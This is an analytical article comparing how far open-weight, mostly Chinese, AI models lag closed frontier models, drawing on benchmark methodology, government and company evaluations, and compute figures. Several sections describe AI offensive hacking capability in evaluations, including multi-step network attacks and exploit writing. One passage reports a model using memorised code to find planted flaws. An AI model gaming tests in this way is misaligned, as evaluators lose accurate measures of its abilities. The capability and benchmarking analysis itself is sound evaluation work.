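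The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises two objections to CAISI's finding. The first is that CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and probably has a political agenda. The second is that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows the American models pulling away.

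CAISI had already answered one version of the first objection in its evaluation, where it says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it cannot have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, but the eight-month figure uses the full set. An advance commitment does not show that the tests and weights were a fair choice, however. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the problems.

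Even a held-out test can give a shorter lag than eight months. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, a reader asked what would follow if V4 Pro officially scored between 40% and 52% on ARC-AGI-2, a range that includes CAISI's 46%. At the highest score levels it crossed, V4 Pro would trail closed models by five months, since they reached those levels in November 2025. At some lower levels, the lag would be eight or nine months. A co-author of the study agreed. CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the organisation that runs it, so its 46% is only roughly comparable to an official score.

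CAISI's next evaluation makes political bias a less likely explanation. In July it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2. A month later Cloutier and colleagues, analysts at a private firm who used different benchmarks, identified GLM-5.2 as the open model that caught up with GPT-5.2. Both comparisons imply a lag of six months. For V4 Pro, two months is a reasonable estimate for someone whose work resembles the public benchmarks, and eight months is near the top of the range the held-out tests support.

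### Why the estimates disagree

#### Public and held-out tests

*How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, gives the most direct measure of how much the lag depends on whether benchmarks are public or private. Across about 110 cases in which an open model reached a closed model's earlier score, the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which cases to accept, and the authors overruled it only to accept cases it had rejected.

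The public and private benchmarks test different skills, however. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, and the lag is clearly longer for reasoning than for the other categories. The study gives privacy as the probable cause, but its data cannot rule out that open models are weaker at reasoning.

A public and a held-out test in the same field make a better comparison, and CAISI has one such pair, in software. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 4.5 times on the held-out test, PortBench. For Opus 4.6, the ratios to V4 Pro were 1.3 and 1.9. GPT-5.5's advantage over GLM-5.2 is also much larger on PortBench, but Claude Opus 4.8 has about twice GLM-5.2's odds on both tests. The gap tends to be wider on the held-out test, but how much wider depends a great deal on which closed model is used for the comparison.

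Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months seems to contradict this, because METR's tasks are private too. The likely reason is that METR has tested few open models, and a trend line through so few can be off by several months. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR's last result for a Chinese model dated from November 2025, when a version of Kimi K2 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

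#### Training towards the benchmarks

A model can do better on a public test than its general ability would suggest, either because the questions leaked into its training data or because the developer trained it on tasks much like those in the test. Training on similar tasks is easy and breaks no rule. As Cloutier and colleagues explain, developers can build practice environments that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks and reward the model for solving them.

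Closed developers can do this as well, so it shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more, which Epoch AI considers plausible. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that large closed developers depend less on benchmark scores because they have more business customers and learn more from real use. It expects the lag on real work to be even longer than on private benchmarks.

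Kimi K3's scores, for example, may not match its usefulness. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which was less than two months older, on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, but this is partly because Anthropic has built better products around it, so their preference does not measure the model alone.

In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He also noted that Moonshot reported all of K3's scores at the maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than the leading closed models do on similar tests, a difference that benchmarks counting only correct answers don't show. Raschka's index puts K3 only 95 days behind on the day of its release.

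#### Self-reported scores

When developers run their own tests, they can choose the settings that suit their model. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, each of which was checked for this. On six, a single independent tester had run every model in the same way. On four others, developers or users had submitted most of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, every score that marked an open model first reaching a threshold had been added to the paper's data by hand from public and self-reported sources.

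The benchmarks with largely self-reported scores are all public, so self-reporting may explain part of the difference between the public and private results. An inflated score makes an open model appear to reach a performance level earlier than it did. Self-reporting probably matters less for recent years, because the newer data come mostly from independent tests.

#### Faults at third-party hosts

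Testers with private benchmark questions do not want to send them to the developer of the model they are testing. For Chinese open-weight models, they often use another company that hosts the weights and promises not to keep any data. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores, and small losses are hard to spot even when a tester compares several hosts. Because this problem mainly affects open models on private benchmarks, it makes the lag measured on those benchmarks look longer than it is.

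CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights on its own rented servers with the developer's recommended settings. To check that the models were working properly, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores for V4 Pro and two of Z.ai's for GLM-5.2, using the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appears to serve. These were question-and-answer tests, so they might not reveal a fault that shows up only in long agent tasks. But CAISI still found lags of six and eight months, so faulty hosting is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

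Some private benchmarks also favour closed models because their developers have had more chance to see the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's testers send its questions to closed models through the developers' own APIs, but to open models through outside hosts. Any benefit would raise closed models' scores and lengthen the estimated lag. Given the errors in both public and private benchmarks, the public estimate of four to six months is probably too short and the private estimate of eight to ten months too long.

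#### Which models are compared

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while most of the other estimates compare closed models with open ones. Epoch AI has made both comparisons using the same index. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. That is twice the 3.5-month lag it found between open and closed models over nearly the same period. In 2023 and 2024, American open models such as Llama shortened the lag for open models but not for Chinese ones.

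CAISI's eight-month estimate is therefore less of an outlier than it looks beside the open-weight estimates. V4 Pro was also not clearly the best open model when CAISI tested it. Artificial Analysis scored it at 52 at the end of April, behind Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, both at 54. V4 Pro scores higher than both on the later version of the index that yaroslavvb used.

The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are included. In its July evaluation, CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It also included Claude Mythos Preview, which most people could not use at the time. This is the right comparison for a government assessing the technology's capabilities, but a paying customer gets somewhat less from the closed models, at least for tasks that the safeguards block.

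Buyers who rule out Chinese models face a longer lag. When Amazon's Ergo came out in December, it was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, almost three times K3.1 Pro's lag at its release.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag was short when Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 came out, grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026, at least on benchmarks that are mostly public.

Several measures show that the gap between open and closed models was smallest in early 2025 and has grown since. In Mozilla's figures, the score gap fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August 2024 and almost zero in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 by July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, on both public and private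 benchmarks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that on WeirdML, one of those private benchmarks, open models had still not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months.

The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show the lag starting to shrink. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it scored below o3, a closed model that was then 7.5 months old. Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored below GPT-5, which was 5.7 months old, and Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. When Kimi K3 came out in July, the closed model just ahead of it was 4.7 months old. The 7.5-month figure is fragile, because with one more point V3.2 would have passed o3, and the next closed model above it, GPT-5, was less than four months old. The decline from January to July is smaller but does not depend on such a narrow margin.

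thezvi doubts that K3 marked a change of pace, because its preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Hacking is the one field where a government tester has tracked the lag for more than a year, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI saw it fall from six to ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026.

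CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but its tests changed in between. The results it lists for GLM-5.2 include a new hacking benchmark but no test of abstract reasoning, one of the areas where V4 Pro had done badly. Held-out tests therefore do not yet show a clear decline in the lag.

Cloutier and colleagues find a simpler pattern across three eras of language models, with open models taking half as long in each new era to match its first closed model. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek R1, so the pattern implies about 17 months for the era before. In the current era of agents, open models took 4.8 months.

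That trend rests on three points, and the last two depend on the paper's choices. The paper starts the current era with Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on the paper's benchmarks. Starting with GPT-5.2 would make the latest figure six months. In the reasoning era, the original R1 had already passed several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. If the paper had made the other choice in both cases, the lag would have grown from one era to the next.

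Closed developers also release models much more often than they used to. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, and the frontier advanced by about two releases in that time. The more recent lag is 4.8 months, in which the frontier advanced by almost three releases. Users of open models can therefore be just as many releases behind even when the lag in months is shorter.

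#### Scores from different versions of an index

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between open models and the frontier appears to have grown from three points to ten in a month. In October 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. K3.1 Pro scored only 47 on the November version, which makes the gap 18 points. These scores do not show how much of the increase came from Fable 5.2 and how much from the new tests.

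The same thing had happened in September. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5's 60. Tom's Hardware reports that after Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, K3 scored 44, nine points behind the 53 of the new leader, Fable 5.1.

Using one version throughout, as yaroslavvb does, creates a different problem, because older models are judged on newer tests. On version 4.1 the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag is smallest just a month after that peak. Version 4.1 consists of tests that were hard in 2026. V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus on those, but on the tests of its own time it nearly matched GPT-4o, a newer and better model. Part of the steep fall in the lag since then may therefore reflect open developers learning to build models that can do the kind of work the 2026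 tests measure.

Raschka's fixed index shows no such steep decline. According to Head Topics, the release-day lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1 in January 2025, 95 for K3 in July 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in November. It has fallen since R1 but is hardly shorter than for Llama 3.1. The lag also did not collapse in November, since on 3 December it was 93 days, almost the same as K3's in July.

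#### The forecast for 3 December 2026

The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin extended that trend in a straight line and forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

Dborin did not take the forecast seriously and showed in the same article why it was likely to fail. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Most of the individual lags were growing moderately. The main exception was coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. That improvement had pulled the headline index down, but it could not continue at the same rate because so little of the coding lag was left.

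Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would make up their 4.4-month lag and overtake closed ones in the summer of 2027. But Mozilla estimated the open models' rate from the same few METR results as the lag, so a handful of new tests could move that date by years or show that open models are not on course to overtake closed ones at all.

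## How the lag differs by task

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the end of 2026, scores almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming benchmark and less than half as much on another. Overall estimates of the lag average over differences like these. Moonshot AI published 47 results for the model, and IT之家 reprinted them. The table gives ten, in percent. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, and HLE-Diamond is a refined version of it.

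| Benchmark | Type of task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | agent work at a command line | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Program Bench | programming | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific work at a command line | 38.1 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
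| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 94.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 93.9 |
| HLE-Full, with tools | academic questions | 70.0 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| HLE-Full, without tools | academic questions | 51.1 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | academic questions | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| PerceptionBench | understanding images | 68.3 | 63.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 |
| ExploitBench | building software exploits | 74.7 | 83.0 | 100 | 91.0 |

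The subject of a test is a poor guide to how far K3.1 Pro trails the closed models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Program Bench both involve programming, but on the first K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Opus 5.5 and more than seven points ahead of the other two closed models, while on the second Opus 5.5's odds of success are four times K3.1 Pro's. On GPQA-Diamond, all four models are within 2.4 points of each other, a difference that means little given that CAISI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at about two points. On HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are three times K3.1 Pro's.

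Most of these results show a score gap rather than a lag, because Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro only with recent closed models. Fable 5.1 is a rough marker for the lag, since it came out about two months before K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro beats it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests a lag of less than two months on that benchmark. It loses on Program Bench and HLE-Diamond, so the lag on those is longer than two months, and possibly much longer.

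Moonshot lists the closed models' scores as "w/ fallback". This probably means another model answered when a safeguard blocked the first model. If so, some of the closed scores are lower than the models could achieve.

### Mathematics, science and images

In mathematics, the lag is larger on harder problems. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on sets of 30 to 58 problems from three school competitions, and the two models' scores differed by about half a problem per set. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. On the much harder FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still trailed a closed model seven months older.

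Some science tests have the same weakness. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark in Moonshot's list, six models from five companies all score between 78.9 and 81.9. The safety non-profit SaferAI gives a better indication of the lag. It found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

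Open models are further behind at reasoning about images. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If progress was steady, that lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points, which a buyer who needed this skill would have noticed.

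K3.1 Pro's results on images depend on whether it can run Python code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. Moonshot ran three of the image benchmarks both ways. Without Python, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 3.1 points on CharXiv, 3.6 on MMMU-Pro and 4 on ZeroBench. With Python, it trails by 0.4 points on CharXiv and is slightly ahead on the other two. It beats GPT-6 Astra on all three with Python but trails it on all three without. BenchCAD, a design benchmark, is an exception, because K3.1 Pro is level with Opus 5.5 without tools and 3.5 points behind with them.

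### Office work and real users

Open models do well at office work. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 first at automating tasks in business software. It ranked K3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long knowledge-work tasks. K3 scored 732 points higher on that test than Kimi K2.6, released three months earlier.

AA-Briefcase uses chess-style Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On a newer version of the benchmark, Moonshot lists K3.1 Pro at 1678 points and Opus 5.5 at 1803. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about two comparisons in three. K3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

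K3.1 Pro does less well with real users. It came thirteenth in Agent Arena, which ranks models on people's ordinary sessions with AI agents rather than on votes between pairs of answers. The ranking uses signs of success or failure, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, to estimate how each model compares with the average. Based on more than 17,500 sessions, the estimate for K3.1 Pro is 5.1% above average. All twelve models ahead of it are closed, but its rank can't be converted into a lag because a company can have several versions of its models in the ranking.

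K3.1 Pro's rank among open models also varies by measure. It ranks first at running commands without errors, at 7.9% above average, whereas K3 was 4.5% below. It ranks fourth on the share of tasks that users explicitly confirm as finished.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt and about the same background information as a new employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. With so few tasks this is weak evidence, but as in Agent Arena, open models look worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

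### Hacking

Testers have measured the lag in hacking more thoroughly than in any other field. AISI's July 2026 study used 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at a much lower running cost. The results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, so easy tasks do not account for the match. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI found in internal tests during 2025.

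In the long test, models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

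AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show how a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which may make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

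In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. The average understates the risk, because someone who can make repeated attempts may need only an occasional success.

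The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

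Open models have caught up at finding software flaws but still trail at exploiting them. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports a test by the security company Semgrep on a common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the data they request. On a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalizes false alarms, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at producing working exploits.

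Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench it scored below both but above the other models Z.ai tested.

In September, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help. The same ability had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and the researchers write that the open rivals the company expected have now arrived. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic has an interest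 in drawing attention to the dangers of unrestricted rivals, but Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI, which had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, though The Straits Times notes that the scenarios were not identical.

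Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed how GLM-5.3 found them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that in some runs the memory gave the model its first clue, while in others it only supported what the model had already found. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so scores for finding flaws may overstate how well any model would do on unfamiliar code, but the finding does not show that open models benefit more than closed ones.

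### Four months or six to seven

CAISI estimated in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the same model, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity.

Much of the difference may come from which dates are used. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. OpenAI released those two models in early March and late April. The lag from those releases is about six to seven months if measured to mid-October, when Epoch published its estimate, and about four to five if measured to 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai initially held back the weights to finish its safety work,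 and the shorter figure doesn't include that delay.

Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3 and six above Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

It is unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a closed model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged two months less in hacking. Epoch's figures show the opposite pattern, with an overall lag of four months in early 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. CAISI's comparison is better because Epoch's two figures cover different periods, but it applies to only one model, and both Z.ai and Moonshot decide how much hacking ability to train into each release. K3.1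 Pro trails all three closed models on ExploitBench, but Moonshot deliberately left cybersecurity data out of its training.

### Why some tasks lag more than others

#### Tasks that a program can check

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) predicted that coding was the one field where open models would stay close behind, because so much code is public and models can be trained with automatic rewards. A computer can check some kinds of work, for example by running a program's tests, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of such tasks and reward each success without paying anyone to grade the answers. Lambert helps build the Olmo family of open models at the research institute Ai2.

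GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for this. It differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, according to the Z.ai announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment. The extra training moved Z.ai from fifth place to second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. In the same few weeks, GLM-5.3 made its large gain in building exploits, another task whose results a program can check.

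A model can be much stronger at one kind of task than at others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest DeepSWE score of any model in Moonshot's list, 77%, but scores only 21.6% on HLE-Diamond.

Open-weight models can still trail on tasks that can be checked automatically. On CAISI's private PortBench, which scores programs by running tests on them, GLM-5.2 got 42% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. The most likely reason is that training on checkable tasks mainly improves a model at tasks similar to those in its training, so it helps less on a test the developer has never seen.

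#### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability at each step grow over a long task. Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model has the same probability *p* of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The probability of finishing is then *p*³². A model with a 99% chance of success at each step finishes 72% of the time, while one with a 97% chance finishes 38% of the time.

The results on AISI's 32-step network allow a rough test of this idea. The average number of steps completed should be *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². The table shows the value of *p* that would produce each average AISI and CAISI measured, and how many of ten runs should reach the end at that value.

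| Model | Average step reached | Implied success per step | Complete runs out of ten, predicted | Complete runs out of ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92% | 0.7 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 96% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Leading closed models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 8 | 6 and 7 |

The predictions are roughly right, given that each model had only ten runs. K3's low average and single complete run could therefore come from a difference of less than four points per step. The predictions are all somewhat too high, which would make sense if later steps were harder than earlier ones.

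Real agents do not work quite like this, because they can notice a mistake and try again. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that an obstacle stopped it rather than a series of random mistakes.

Compounding alone also cannot explain a longer lag, since it affects closed models just as much. GLM-5.2 got only as far through the network as the older Opus 4.5. If it had been as reliable at each step as Opus 4.6 was in February, it would have got as far as Opus 4.6 did, and its lag would have been four months on both short and long tasks. GLM-5.2 may have been slightly less reliable than Opus 4.6 without this showing on the short tasks, since success rates of 97% and 99% differ by only one or two tasks out of 70. Or it may have lacked something that only long tasks require, such as the ability to keep to a plan.

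The research firm Lyptus applied METR's measure, the length of task a model can handle, to 291 hacking tasks in a study that included ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind. That length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as frontier models could. In the simple model above, half the length corresponds to roughly double the error rate per step.

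The token budget had an even larger effect than the lag. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that takes about ten months at the usual pace of progress. A comparison of two models on long tasks can therefore be badly wrong if one is allowed more tokens.

#### Broad knowledge

A model that cannot look anything up must rely on the facts stored in its weights, and storing rare facts takes more weights and training data. If open models store fewer facts, search and other tools should help them more than they help closed models.

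The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this well. With tools, K3.1 Pro's score rises by 19 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's by 16, while the three closed models gain between 4 and 8. K3.1 Pro moves from last to first among the four models in the table. K3.1 Pro matches the closed models on GPQA-Diamond without tools, but this is weak evidence against the pattern because those scores are too close to 100% to show much of a difference.

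Open models may also trail for reasons other than missing knowledge. From the full exam to HLE-Diamond, K3.1 Pro's score falls 12 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's falls 21, while Opus 5.5's rises one and GPT-6 Astra's rises 12. If open models only knew less, they should trail by similar amounts on both versions. Their scores would drop on the refined version if their developers had trained towards the original, although the refined version's questions may also demand more reasoning.

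The claim that broad knowledge needs scale is harder to test, because K3.1 Pro is itself large, at 2.8 trillion weights, and the leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models. There is good evidence that open models do worse on obscure questions when they cannot use tools, but it is conjecture that they do worse because they are smaller or trained on less data.

#### Learning from users

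Millions of people use closed models for their daily work, and the developers can learn from the models' failures. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also by Lambert, argues that learning from users has become the first clear technical area in which closed developers can pull ahead. They run popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and may be able to train models directly on users' feedback. Developers of open models see less of this feedback because other companies host their models and some customers run the weights privately.

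Lambert offers this as a bet, and it remains conjecture. K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place on Agent Arena and the open models' trouble with Epoch AI's tasks are consistent with it, but equally consistent with open developers having focused too much on benchmarks. Moonshot also raised its users' satisfaction considerably between K3 and K3.1 Pro, in about three months and on the same base model. Other developers can evidently find other ways to acquire some of what closed developers learn from their users.

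In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests a broader cause, which is that open models generalise less well to new situations. He bases this partly on GLM-5.2's longer lag on AISI's simulated network, which AISI itself considers weak evidence. He also thought Kimi K3 looked tuned to its benchmarks. K3's second place on AA-Briefcase counts against this, because that test is private and long, and a model that generalised badly should have done poorly on it.

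## Compute, copied methods and the decision to publish weights

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. IFP puts the actual lag at about half that. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, anything that helps Chinese models stay close to the frontier also narrows the lag for open models.

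### How large the compute gap is

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists these figures and reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI started from a larger base. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025.

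Chinese start-ups have far less to spend than their American rivals. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China's big technology companies have more money. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on course for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly three times their 2024 total, according to SemiAnalysis figures in World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*. But Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter alone. Not all of this money goes to AI in either country. Chinese companies also get less for their money when they buy domestic chips, which Goldman Sachs estimates cost two to four times as much as imported ones for the same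 computing power.

Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in March. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the chips can draw. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, but Colossus 2 is also growing.

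Horinger is short of chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as those in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese data centre would do only 40% as much computing as an American one with the same power supply. Huawei cannot easily make up for this with more chips, because it has too little of the fast memory they need. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

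Comparing two sites does not show how much compute any one developer can use, since Chinese developers also rent chips elsewhere. Estimates of China's total compute are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in April 2026 by two separate methods, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. IFP's more recent estimate is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The compute gap between the United States and China also seems smaller than the gap between their leading developers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one.

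### Original research and copying

A developer with less compute can try to use it more efficiently. Ho argues that this closes the gap only if the efficiency gains help the follower more than the leader. If both companies adopt a method that halves the compute needed for some result, a tenfold gap in compute between them remains tenfold.

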